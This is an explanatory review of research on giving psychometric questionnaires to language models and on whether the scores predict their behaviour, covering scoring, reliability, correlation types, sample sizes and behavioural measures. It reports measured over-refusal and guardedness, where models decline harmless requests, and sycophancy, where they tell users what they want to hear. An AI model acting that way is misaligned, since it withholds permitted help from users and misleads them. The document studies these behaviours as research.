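# Self-report questionnaires as predictors of language model behaviour on open-ended tasks

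## Questionnaires given to language models

In a self-report questionnaire, respondents answer questions or respond to statements about their own tendencies, and a researcher scores the answers. Psychologists developed the method for people, but researchers now also use it on large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and read the scores as measures of caution, agreeableness, values or bias. *A Psychometric Critique of Big Five Testing in Large Language Models* (Zierahn, 2026) reports that the scores are increasingly used to compare systems and to inform claims about governance. People who use the scores in these ways usually assume that the scores also describe how a model behaves when it writes freely, gives advice or carries out a task.

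Contreras (2026) tested that assumption in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. The study gave 25 models a questionnaire about how they usually respond to users, collected their replies to 20 everyday requests, and paid people to rate a sample of the replies. One of the tendencies it measured was guardedness, a reluctance to engage with requests that might be risky. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash had the highest guardedness score of the 25 based on its own answers, 1.49 standard deviations above the average (the standard deviation measures how widely scores spread), but the raters scored its replies 1.38 below the average. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.86 below the average on the questionnaire and 1.43 above it from the raters.

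The raters judged whether a reply held back from fully engaging with the request, which is a broader category than refusal. One request was to explain how magic mushrooms might help with depression and what the risks are. At its extreme, guardedness becomes over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests that look unsafe. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests, gives the example "how to kill a Python process", a routine programming question.

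Single cases are weak evidence, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from the same developer as Flash, scored 1.20 above average on the questionnaire and 1.22 above average in the ratings. The ratings are also noisy, with standard errors between 0.46 and 0.98 for these three models.

### Administration and scoring

Each statement or question in a questionnaire is an item, and the tendency that a group of items is meant to measure is a construct. Contreras wrote 240 statements for models about observable habits ("I tend to") instead of inner states ("I feel"). Contreras left out words such as "always" and "never" because they draw the same answer from every respondent. The model receives a statement, an instruction to rate how well it describes the model's typical behaviour, and a Likert scale, which here has five levels of agreement from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The model must reply with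 one number, so its answer is closed-ended, meaning that it is chosen from options the researcher supplied.

Contreras used a new conversation for each item, so that no answer could influence the next. The *Pinocchio Inventory (PI-48)*, another questionnaire written for models, is given to the model as a single form of 60 rows, so each item appears alongside all the others.

A language model can also answer the same item with a 3 on one occasion and a 4 on the next, because it picks its words partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. Researchers therefore ask each item many times and average the answers. Contreras put every item to every model 30 times, with one temperature and one wording of the instructions. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, collected 27 answers per item by combining three sets of instructions, three temperatures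 and three repeats, so their averages also reduce the effect of how the instructions were worded.

Some models expose the probability of each possible answer, and repetition then becomes unnecessary. If p1 to p5 are the probabilities of the answers 1 to 5, the expected score is

1 × p1 + 2 × p2 + 3 × p3 + 4 × p4 + 5 × p5.

A model that gives the answer 4 a probability of 0.7 and the answer 5 a probability of 0.3 scores 4.3. For the seven models in Contreras's set that expose these probabilities, the formula gave almost exactly the same scores as the 30 repeats. Probabilities and written answers do not always agree, however. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that the probabilities of a reply's first word or symbol do not match the written answers of models after instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It also reports that one small model, Llama2-7b-Chat,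 refused survey questions 51.4 per cent of the time. No model in Contreras's 2026 data refused more than 0.1 per cent of the time, though statements about answering style are blander than questions on sensitive topics.

Scoring must account for the direction of each item. Agreement with "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for" raises the verbosity score, while agreement with "I match the length of my response to the complexity of the question" lowers it. Psychometricians call the second kind of item reverse-keyed. On a five-point scale, the researcher replaces the answer x to a reverse-keyed item with 6 − x. A model that answers 4 to the first statement and 2 to the second gets 4 and 4, for an average of 4. A model that answers 4 to both gets 4 and 2, for an average of 3, so a habit of agreeing regardless of content largely cancels out. The score on the construct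 is the mean over all its items and all runs.

Contreras used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups statements whose answers rise and fall together. This left 100 of the 240 statements in five groups: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

### Questionnaires written for people

Most of this research uses questionnaires from human psychology. The most common is the Big Five Inventory, which measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In the 44-item version, each item completes the stem "I see myself as someone who". For example, agreeing with "is talkative" raises the extraversion score. Sixteen items are reverse-keyed, so agreeing with them lowers the score for the trait they measure.

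The Portrait Values Questionnaire concerns what a respondent considers important. Each of its 40 items describes a person in a sentence or two, such as someone who cares about having new ideas and likes to do things in an original way. The respondent rates on a six-point scale how much that person is like them. Jongwook Han (2026), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, presents evidence that models have memorised items from popular inventories, including this one.

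Researchers disagree about whether the Big Five describe language models. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren't Human*, check models' answers against six defining characteristics of personality and conclude that the answers do not fully meet any of them. This is an objection to calling the scores a personality, but the scores could still predict behaviour.

Writers use the term "forced choice" in two senses. In many papers on language models it means any closed-ended answer. Contreras uses it this way for a further 60 items in which the model reads a short scenario and picks one of four responses. In psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, the term has a narrower sense, ranked forced choice, in which the respondent picks between statements matched for desirability instead of rating each one. On a Likert scale, a respondent can appear desirable on two counts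 by agreeing strongly with both "I am careful with facts" and "I am considerate of people's feelings", whereas in the ranked format the respondent has to choose between them. Some uses fit neither sense neatly, such as the one in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), where the forced choice is a comparison between two situations.

### Reliability and predictive validity

Questionnaires appeal to researchers largely because they are cheap. A script can read a one-digit answer, so Zierahn could give a Big Five inventory to 244 models from 49 families. Measuring behaviour takes more work. Contreras collected 2,500 replies but had people rate only 300 of them, all replies to short requests. The 151 raters supplied 906 ratings, about three per reply, and were paid US$2.50 a session, or about US$380 in total. That is not a large sum, but long tasks that only an expert can assess would cost far more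 to rate. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, give this as the reason to study questionnaires. Developers are placing models in clinical decision support, financial advice and tutoring, and a cheap test would help them anticipate how the models will act. Funder (2009), in *Persons, behaviors and situations*, complains that psychologists keep returning to questionnaires because the data are cheap, although nobody cares about questionnaire responses for their own sake.

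Inexpensive questionnaires are useful only if their scores have both reliability and predictive validity. Reliability is how far a measurement gives the same result when the researcher repeats it or splits it in halves. Predictive validity is how well a score predicts a criterion, which is a separate measure of behaviour. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) makes a similar distinction between consistency across variants of prompts and items, and the prediction of later behaviour together with theoretically expected correlations between tests.

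Researchers usually express both properties as a correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to +1. At +1, models' scores on the two measures rise together in an exact straight line; at 0, there is no straight-line relation; and at −1, one score falls in an exact straight line as the other rises. An r from a small sample is imprecise, so careful researchers add a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repeated studies. If the interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no correlation. With 25 models, Contreras's intervals extend about 0.35 to 0.45 either side of the estimate, and Contreras calculates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 with reasonable certainty would take about 50 models.

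A score can be perfectly reliable and still predict nothing. The number of letters in a model's name, for example, is the same every time it is counted and differs between models, but nobody would use it to forecast which models refuse harmless requests. Questionnaire answers are less arbitrary, but they can have the same weakness if training has taught a model to repeat a stock description of itself regardless of how it behaves elsewhere. In Contreras's data, scores from one half of the runs correlated at 0.965 or more with scores from the other half, while scores and human ratings of behaviour correlated at 0.09 on average.

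Reliability still limits how much validity a study can detect. The highest correlation to expect between two measures is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For guardedness, the questionnaire's reliability was 0.975 and that of the human ratings was 0.62, so the expected correlation could be no higher than √(0.975 × 0.62), or about 0.78, even if the questionnaire captured guardedness perfectly.

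### How well questionnaires predict what people do

A correlation of 0.2 between a language model's questionnaire score and its behaviour is similar to what researchers find in people. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), as quoted by Funder, the psychologist Walter Mischel proposed the name "personality coefficient" for the correlation of 0.20 to 0.30 that researchers found almost whenever they compared a trait measured by questionnaire with something other than another questionnaire. Funder notes that Richard Nisbett raised the upper limit to 0.40 in 1980. Kocielnik and colleagues report that the correlation between broad traits and specific behaviours is rarely more than about 0.20.

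These figures are low but not useless. If half of all people do something, a guess about whether a given person does it is right 50 per cent of the time. In the calculation Funder cites, a correlation of 0.30 to 0.40 raises the accuracy to 65 to 70 per cent.

Stated intentions predict behaviour better. Kocielnik and colleagues give a correlation of about 0.47 between a person's stated intention to do a specific thing and whether they do it. The figure comes from research on the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that people's actions follow from their intentions, and that their intentions depend on their attitude to the act, the social pressure around it and the control they feel they have over it. Armitage and Conner (2001), in *Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour*, pooled 185 studies of the theory and found that it accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

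That average covers both self-reported and observed behaviour. The theory accounted for 31 per cent of the variation when people reported their own behaviour, but only 21 per cent when researchers used observed or objective measures. Armitage and Conner also describe a study of tax evasion in which attitudes correlated with what people said they had done but not with official documents. Some of the advantage of intentions therefore comes from people answering consistently about themselves. Researchers who observe a model's behaviour should probably expect a correlation somewhat below 0.47, even if the model is as consistent as a human respondent.

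Questions about intentions predict behaviour better than questions about traits mainly because a question predicts an act better the more closely it describes that act. Work on the theory of planned behaviour specifies that the two should match in target, action, context and time. Kocielnik and colleagues contrast the trait item "I see myself as someone who is cautious" with the intention item "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". In *From Attitudes to Behaviour*, Armitage and Christian list this correspondence among the explanations psychologists examined after finding that general attitudes predicted behaviour poorly. In an earlier meta-analysis that Armitage and Conner cite, asking people how likely they were to do something predicted behaviour slightly better (0.57) than asking what they intended (0.49).

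A question put to a language model can match the behaviour it is meant to predict almost exactly. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026), the researchers show a model a request and ask whether it will refuse, then send the identical request in a fresh conversation and classify the reply. But such close matching removes some of the efficiency that made questionnaires attractive, since each new behaviour needs its own question. Funder also worries that narrow questions predict better almost by definition but explain very little, as when we learn that someone who is dominant in business meetings tends to be dominant in business meetings.

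Broad traits have a different remedy, which is averaging over many acts. One act depends heavily on its circumstances. Macmillan's *The Social-Cognitive Approach*, a textbook chapter, recalls how Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested schoolchildren's honesty in the 1920s and found that cheating in one situation said little about cheating in another. Theodore Newcomb, according to *Integrative Science of the Person*, went through daily records of behaviour and found an average correlation of only about 0.14 across situations. When a researcher averages over many situations, the accidents of each one tend to cancel and the stable part remains. Suppose a questionnaire correlates at 0.20 with behaviour in any single situation, and behaviour in any two situations correlates at Newcomb's 0.14. Its correlation with the average over k situations is then

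0.20 × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.14)).

The figure is 0.42 with ten situations and 0.47 with twenty, which equals the figure for a matched intention and a single act. With more situations it rises more slowly and levels off at about 0.53.

Averaging has a similar effect on ratings of language models. In Contreras's study, human raters and the language models used as a second set of raters agreed on guardedness at 0.60 when they judged single replies and at 0.78 when their ratings were averaged for each rated model. Averaging does not always help, because the formula gives 0 for any number of situations if 0.20 is replaced with 0.

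## What it means for a score to predict behaviour

Contreras's average correlation of 0.09 concerns differences between models. A questionnaire's scores might also predict how one model will react to a new prompt, or which of that model's values are strongest. Researchers use "predict" for all three, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

### Three claims

A between-model correlation uses one questionnaire score and one measure of behaviour from each model, with the same prompts, settings and tasks for all of them. This is the correlation that matters to someone choosing a model. If a hospital wants an assistant that rarely refuses medical questions, and caution scores correlate with refusals across models, the hospital can use the scores to draw up a shortlist.

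A within-model correlation compares a single model's scores and behaviour across different conditions. The researcher changes the temperature, the persona or the system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before the user's first message), then records the score and the behaviour under each condition. Kocielnik and colleagues used about 54 conditions per model. This correlation is useful to someone who has already chosen a model and wants to anticipate a prompt's effect, such as whether a prompt that raises the caution score will also increase refusals.

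A profile comparison also involves one model, but the prompt and settings stay fixed while the traits or values vary. The researcher ranks the model's values by its questionnaire answers, ranks them again by its behaviour, and checks how well the two rankings agree. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) measures this agreement with Spearman's ρ, a correlation between ranks. The result is useful for describing a single model, for example as one that puts benevolence above power.

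A questionnaire can predict how models differ on a trait and still give an inaccurate profile of each model. Suppose training adds two points to every model's honesty score without changing how any model behaves. The correlation between honesty scores and behaviour across models stays the same, but honesty rises relative to the other traits in each model's profile, which makes the profiles less accurate. Shifts common to all models do occur. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* examined eight models, and in all of them power ranked higher and hedonism lower in the profile based on generated text than in the one based on the Portrait Values Questionnaire.

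### A worked example

Between-model and within-model correlations can have opposite signs in the same data. Suppose a researcher measures four models' caution on a seven-point scale and their refusal rate on a set of requests, under each of three system prompts. Each cell below gives the caution score followed by the refusal rate.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.5, 15% | 2.0, 10% | 2.5, 5% |
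| Model 2 | 2.5, 25% | 3.0, 20% | 3.5, 15% |
| Model 3 | 3.5, 35% | 4.0, 30% | 4.5, 25% |
| Model 4 | 4.5, 45% | 5.0, 40% | 5.5, 35% |

Averaged over the prompts, the models score 2, 3, 4 and 5 and refuse 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent of requests, so the between-model correlation is +1. For each model, though, the score rises by half a point from one prompt to the next while the refusal rate falls by 5 percentage points, so the within-model correlation is −1.

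An operator who wants few refusals would be right to choose Model 1 for its low caution score. But an operator who already uses Model 3 and adopts prompt A because it gives the lowest score will get the most refusals, at 35 per cent compared with 25 per cent under prompt C.

If the researcher ignores which model each result came from and correlates all twelve pairs, the answer is about 0.76. The variance of each measure is the variance between the models' averages plus the variance around those averages, which comes to 1.25 + 0.17 for the scores and 125 + 16.7 for the refusal rates. The covariance, which measures how far the two move together, is 12.5 between models and −1.7 within them. The pooled correlation is therefore

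r = (12.5 − 1.7) / √(1.42 × 141.7) = 0.76.

The pooled correlation is high only because these models differ from one another much more than each differs from itself. If the prompts had moved both measures further, the same two perfect relationships would have produced a lower or even negative pooled correlation. A paper therefore needs to state which correlation it reports, because a reader who sees only "a correlation of 0.76 between caution scores and refusals" cannot tell whether the scores are useful for choosing a model, choosing a prompt, or neither.

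Separating the two is simple. Kocielnik and colleagues fitted an equation of the form

behaviour = a + w × (score − the model's average score) + b × (the model's average score),

where w describes the relationship within models and b the relationship between them. In the example, w is −10 percentage points per point of caution and b is +10. In their own data, w was close to zero for every Big Five trait they tested, while some values of b were large. For example, models with higher average neuroticism took fewer risks in a card game. With only 11 models, that is weak evidence about models in general, but it does show that the two relationships can come apart in practice.

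### How much of the behaviour a model shows

A correlation also does not measure the level of behaviour. If the four models refused 1, 2, 3 and 4 per cent of requests on average, the between-model correlation would still be +1. The hospital would know which model refuses most, but not whether that model refuses 4 per cent of requests or 40 per cent.

Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026), in *AuAu*, found a large difference of this kind when they tested 17 models for authoritarian attitudes. They took statements from 15 questionnaires written for people, had the models respond in their own words, and used other language models to judge whether the responses were authoritarian. The estimated rate of authoritarian responses ranged from 15 per cent for YandexGPT 5 Lite to 79 per cent for GigaChat. When the models wrote about political issues in reply to realistic requests, the rates were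 about 1 to 8 per cent. Across 14 of the models the two rates still correlated at 0.65, although the confidence interval ran from 0.02 to 0.91. When the models answered the questionnaires by picking from a scale instead, the correlation was 0.01.

The two percentages are not fully comparable because, as Einwiller and colleagues point out, a realistic request may give a model fewer opportunities to express an authoritarian view than a statement it has to judge. For the same reason, a questionnaire rate should not be read as a forecast of how often users will see the behaviour.

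To forecast the level of a behaviour, a researcher has to measure the scores and the behaviour in some models, fit a formula that predicts the behaviour from the scores, and test the formula on a model left out of the fitting. Einwiller and colleagues did this with 14 models, leaving out each in turn, using the rates from the questionnaires and from a set of short scenarios. The average error was about 1.3 percentage points, which is large compared with true rates of about 1 to 8 per cent. They concluded that questionnaires and short scenarios cannot replace realistic prompts where precision matters.

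A conversion formula may also fail in a new setting. Kocielnik and colleagues measured how often models changed their answers to moral dilemmas after seeing a contrary opinion. Several models almost never changed their answers when their questionnaire responses appeared earlier in the same conversation, but changed 75 to 100 per cent of them when the questionnaire was in a separate conversation.

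### How many models a study needs

For a between-model correlation, the sample size is the number of models. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a correlation that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80 per cent. "Detect" here means that the 95 per cent confidence interval excludes zero. To work out the power, a researcher converts the correlation with the Fisher transformation,

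z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)).

In a sample of n independent models, z has a roughly normal distribution with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). For 80 per cent power, the true z must be 2.80 standard errors from zero (1.96 for the confidence interval plus 0.84 for the power), so the study needs

n = 3 + (2.80 / z)².

A study needs about 85 models to have 80 per cent power to detect a true correlation of 0.3. It needs about 194 to detect a correlation of 0.2, which would be unremarkable for a human personality trait. Contreras's 25 models give that power only for correlations of about 0.53 or more. The minimum rises to 0.69 with 14 models and 0.76 with 11. Kocielnik and colleagues, who had 11, describe their between-model test as underpowered.

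A null result from so few models is therefore weak evidence that no correlation exists. Positive results from small studies can overstate the correlation. With 11 models, the confidence interval excludes zero only if the estimated correlation is at least 0.60. If the true correlation is 0.3, every statistically significant positive estimate is at least double the true value.

Averaging over several constructs reduces the uncertainty somewhat. Contreras could not rule out a moderate correlation for any single tendency, but the interval for the average correlation over all five ran from −0.07 to 0.18, so a moderate correlation across all of them is unlikely.

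### Models from the same developer

These calculations assume that the models are independent, but models from the same developer usually are not. Contreras notes that they share training data and post-training methods, so the 25 models, which came from 17 developers, provide less evidence than 25 independent models would.

Suppose a study includes ten models from each of two developers. One developer trains its models to describe themselves as cautious and to refuse often, while the other does neither. Even if scores and refusals are unrelated among each developer's models, the 20 models together will show a strong positive correlation. That correlation comes from a single comparison between two companies, which differ in many other ways. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) warns of the same problem with a different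 kind of measurement, where differences between model families could account for an entire correlation across models.

Statisticians describe the loss of information with the design effect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard formula, which for models in families is

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where m is the number of models per family and ρ is the correlation between members of a family. If 24 models come from eight families of three and ρ is 0.5, they carry as much information as 12 independent models. Strictly, the formula is for the precision of an average. For a correlation, ρ is roughly the family resemblance on the questionnaire multiplied by the family resemblance in behaviour, so the loss is greatest when both are high.

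A common check is to leave out each model family in turn and recalculate the correlation. When Contreras did this for verbosity, the tendency with the strongest correlation, the result ranged from 0.20 to 0.47, so no single developer's models had produced the positive correlation. The questionnaire itself was less stable. Without OpenAI's four models, the pattern of statements that defines verbosity matched the original at only 0.61, on an index where 0.95 counts as equivalent. This check also cannot detect a correlation that depends on two families with the same peculiarity, because one of them always remains.

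Resampling by family deals with uncertainty more directly. In an ordinary bootstrap, a researcher draws models at random from the sample, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original sample, then recalculates the correlation and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95 per cent of the results form the confidence interval. Resampling by family draws whole developers instead, so all of a developer's models enter or leave together. This usually widens the interval if models from the same developer resemble one another. As *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) explains, resampling shows whether a result is stable across the models tested, but does not add to their number.

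A researcher can also look for the relationship within each model family. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* calculates a separate correlation for each family, then shuffles results only within families to test whether chance could produce an equally strong association. It also adjusts for model size, since the two measures might correlate only because larger models score higher on both. But families are small. Five models can be ordered in only 120 ways, so even a perfect match between scores and behaviour has a p-value of 2/120, or about 0.017, if the researcher counts a perfect reversal as equally extreme. With four models, a perfect match has a p-value of 0.083, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

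Grouping by developer may not capture all the dependence between models. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) argues that separate language models are not independent of one another. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models classified the same software packages, and their combined answers were equivalent to about 1.6 independent evaluations. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that different models made similar errors when estimating quantities, and that errors were not distinguishably more alike within model families than between them. The last two papers tested accuracy, so their figures may not carry over to questionnaires. An error that all models share equally would not distort a between-model correlation,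 since it shifts every model's score by the same amount. But if models are alike in most respects, there are fewer differences for a questionnaire to detect.

### Repeated samples do not add models

Language models make it easy to collect large datasets. Contreras collected 258,097 questionnaire responses but weighted repeated runs so that each model counted once in the factor analysis, which kept the effective sample at 25.

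*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls it pseudoreplication when an analysis treats repeated responses from one model as if they came from separate participants. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that responses from fresh conversations may be independent draws from one model's possible answers, but they all come from the same parameters and training history. Collecting more of them gives more information about that model, but none about how other models differ from it.

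Treating repeated answers from the same model as independent observations can make a confidence interval far too narrow. Suppose four models give a between-model correlation of 0.76. The Fisher formula gives an interval of −0.74 to 0.99, which is too wide to be of much use. If the researcher questions each model 300 times and enters the results as 1,200 independent observations with the same correlation, the interval shrinks to 0.74 to 0.79, even though the study still has only four models.

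*The Granularity Gap* (2026) analysed 8,830 responses from eight variants of Gemini to study sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The responses were not independent, because the same 350 prompts were used repeatedly. The design effect was 5.15, so the responses were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones, and the published confidence intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. This correction accounts only for the repeated prompts. A claim about language models in general would still rest on a sample of eight variants from one developer.

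Repeating a prompt makes each model's score more reliable, but it is a mistake to count the repetitions as the sample. For a within-model correlation, a researcher gains more from new prompts or personas than from running the same prompt again, and even a precise result for one model applies only to that model. A profile comparison is limited by the number of traits. The Big Five has only five, which can be ranked in 120 possible orders, the same number as for five models. When a study covers very few models, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* recommends treating comparisons between them as descriptions of those models alone.

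### Too little variation

A correlation can be near zero because the scores or the behaviour hardly vary. Contreras found that every model rated itself low on deference, with scores from 1.01 to 1.98 on the five-point scale. The standard deviation was 0.32, compared with 0.66 for responsiveness.

If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter around it, narrowing the spread of scores changes the correlation from r to

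r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²),

where u is the new standard deviation divided by the old one. Halving the spread turns a correlation of 0.50 into 0.28. The number of models needed to detect it rises from about 29 to about 100. Contreras's low correlation for deference might therefore reflect the narrow range of scores, though unreliable ratings of behaviour, which researchers can correct for separately, would also pull it down.

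Models can also differ little in their behaviour. Most of the models in Einwiller and colleagues' study gave few authoritarian responses to realistic requests. With 1,000 requests per model, the estimate of a true rate of 2 per cent has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points even if the judge makes no mistakes, so a difference of half a point between two models could easily be chance. Much of the correlation between scores and behaviour then depends on the few models with clearly higher rates.

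When a study tests a single model, the variation in scores and behaviour has to come from the conditions, and small changes to the settings may not produce any. Kocielnik and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini gave almost identical answers to Big Five items whatever the settings. In their sycophancy test, 99.7 per cent of results were at the bottom of the scale when a questionnaire in the same conversation had asked about exercising independent judgement. No score could correlate with behaviour in that condition, so their analysis relied on the contrast with a condition about deferring to others.

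Kocielnik and colleagues also checked whether a lack of variation might explain why Big Five scores failed to predict behaviour within models. They found no scores stuck at either end of the scale when they varied the settings, which makes that explanation less likely. But variation is useful only if it is systematic. If a score changes because the model happened to sample different words, there is no reason to expect its behaviour in another conversation to change too. They therefore repeated the experiment with 30 personas, which give a model different characters to adopt.

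Researchers can avoid a narrow range of scores by choosing very different models, but this makes the correlation less useful for some decisions. A questionnaire that separates small, lightly trained models from the leading commercial assistants may not help a hospital choose between three of those assistants.

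## Measuring behaviour on open-ended tasks

When questionnaire scores do not correlate with measured behaviour, the questionnaire may be a poor predictor or the behavioural measure may be flawed. Researchers use "behaviour" for anything from picking one of four options to searching the web for a user, so the behavioural measure needs as much scrutiny as the questionnaire.

### From multiple choice to tool use

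The least open-ended measure of behaviour is a dilemma with a fixed set of answers. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) turned 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice into 15,000 such dilemmas. Each has four possible actions, each expressing a different one of the ten values in the Portrait Values Questionnaire. The study found only a weak match between the values that models reported and the values behind the actions they chose, and a weak match in people too.

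A script can score these choices, and every model sees the same options. But the answers are closed-ended, and outside a test a model might recommend something other than the four actions. A weak match between self-reports and choices can also come from the format alone, rather than from a gap between self-description and behaviour. Contreras's 60 multiple-choice scenarios and 240 statements were both questionnaires and covered the same tendencies, yet the 25 models' rankings on the two were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07.

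Laboratory games measure a decision instead, usually about money. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum with another player, who cannot respond. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) explains that researchers consider the game a pure measure of prosociality because the first player has no retaliation to fear. The amount shared is a number, so researchers can record it without a judge and compare it with results from people. In *Interpolative Decoding* (2025), models shared more money as the researchers increased the strength of honesty-humility, a personality trait. But the researchers set the trait's strength themselves, so the result does not show that a questionnaire score would predict how much a model shares.

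Games leave out most of what happens in ordinary use. A model has no money to lose, and splitting a sum with a stranger has little in common with advising a patient. Scoring can also be crude. In the trust game, one player sends money to another in the hope of getting some back, and *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) took the first whole number in the model's reply as the amount sent. Games do at least require the model to act, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that correctly predict an opponent's next move but fail to adapt their own play to it.

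*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) measures which of two actions models recommend when they answer in their own words. The researchers started with 260 questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, discarded those that made no sense as advice, and reworded the remaining 155 as tendencies in giving advice. A language model wrote 16 scenarios for each reworded statement, and the researchers kept the 2,262 that three human reviewers all approved. In one, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but has not checked their savings or work schedule. Each of 25 models answered every scenario 20 times, and an LLM judge, a language model that classifies other models' output, decided which action each answer recommended.

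The judge's task is easy because it only has to match each answer to an action, not rate its quality. The judge agreed with the researchers on all 100 answers they checked, so its error rate is probably below about 3 per cent. However, Taubenfeld and colleagues told the models to commit to one action. Some users do insist on a clear recommendation, but the instruction suppresses hedging, which is the subject of much of a caution questionnaire.

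The answers also varied little, so there was less variation for a questionnaire to predict. Even in scenarios that divided people evenly, a model's repeated answers agreed with one another more than 90 per cent of the time on average. When Taubenfeld and colleagues took one answer from each of ten models, average agreement between the models never fell below 83 per cent. The researchers reduced one cause of this uniformity by comparing self-reports only with scenarios where fewer than 70 per cent of people agreed. When one action is obviously right, a model's choice is weak evidence of its general tendencies.

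*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* does not use a judge. It measures the probability that a model gives to prewritten replies to real queries, because earlier work had found that labelling free text with values is highly prone to error. This method requires access to the model's probabilities. It also covers only five replies per query, and the model might write something unlike any of them.

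Rated free text removes that restriction because the model writes its own reply, which people or LLM judges then rate. This is the closest of these criteria to ordinary use of a chat assistant, but the scores depend on the raters.

The most open-ended tasks used to measure behaviour involve several steps and tools. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 86 everyday tasks, three times each, and collected 4,644 records of the work. The models could search the web, run code and ask questions of a user played by another language model. The researchers classified each record on 23 habits, most of which cannot be seen in a single reply. One habit was whether the model asked the user anything before its first answer. When asked how to limit a child's tablet use, for instance, Claude asked which device it was, while GPT gave instructions for several devices without asking.

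Longer tasks add sources of error. Song and colleagues note that models behave quite differently when users withhold information or grow impatient, so an overly cooperative simulated user would give misleading results. They based the simulated users' writing styles and reactions on real conversations, and human annotators found the messages natural. Their LLM judge matched the majority view of three human annotators on 83.5 per cent of 364 labels and disagreed with it on about 60.

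LLM judges also agree more when they classify habits than when they rate values. When three judges classified the 23 habits in a separate set of records, their agreement was 0.72 on a scale that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. When they rated the same records for the values in the Portrait Values Questionnaire, it was 0.38. It is easier to see whether a model asked a question than whether it acted out of benevolence. Standard questionnaires don't cover the habits that judges recognise reliably, so a researcher who wants to test one has to use constructs that judges find hard to recognise in long tasks.

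It is also unclear how far behaviour in one set of scenarios carries over to another. *Strangers to Themselves* measured how models' behaviour varied across the situations in nine evaluations, then generated new scenarios from descriptions of the same situations and measured the behaviour again. The correlation between the original and new measurements averaged only 0.14, though it was 0.56 for an evaluation of harmful behaviour by models acting as agents. Song and colleagues found more stability, with models' habits remaining recognisable in profiles built from entirely different tasks. The two results are compatible, because averaging over dozens of tasks can reveal a model's general habits without showing which situations will bring out a particular behaviour.

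Much of the evidence that people cite about "behaviour" comes from the less open-ended measures. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* reviews earlier comparisons of questionnaires with behaviour and finds that many used tasks structurally close to questionnaires, or items that nobody had independently shown to measure the intended construct. A questionnaire may therefore predict choices between four options but not what a model writes, or fail to predict how a model splits money in a dictator game but still predict how it gives advice.

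### Prompts, raters and word counts

Contreras's study built its criterion from free-text replies to 20 requests, four for each construct. The requests imitate the casual style of real users and invite a behaviour without requiring it. For verbosity, one user asks for the difference between a crocodile and an alligator, which a model can explain in two sentences or ten paragraphs. For boldness, a user asks for a team name for an accounting department that plays kickball. For deference, a user plans to boil an expensive steak for 20 minutes and asks for thoughts. Each of the 25 models answered each request five times, which produced the 2,500 replies.

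The 300 replies that people rated came from all 25 models and all 20 requests. Each of the 151 raters judged six of these replies, plus a seventh that had a reference rating, to check accuracy. For every reply, they rated five statements, one per construct, such as "The AI provided more information than what was asked for". Raters saw some statements, chosen at random, in reverse-keyed form. A model's score is the average of its ratings. Models typically had 37 ratings, but one had only 17.

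Every reply counts towards every construct, so a model's guardedness score includes ratings of its replies about crocodiles. That may dilute the measure. When Contreras used only the four requests written for guardedness, its correlation with the questionnaire changed from −0.14 to 0.35. But this left only six to nine ratings per model, and the confidence interval included zero, so the change could easily be due to chance.

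Raters often disagreed about individual replies. Their agreement, out of a maximum of 1, was 0.43 for guardedness and 0.18 for responsiveness (whether the reply addressed the user's specific situation). Some of this disagreement averages out over a model's replies. To measure how much, Contreras repeatedly split each model's ratings into random halves, correlated the halves across models, and adjusted for the smaller number of ratings in each half. Reliability was 0.62 for guardedness, 0.50 for boldness, 0.47 for responsiveness, and 0.31 for both deference and verbosity.

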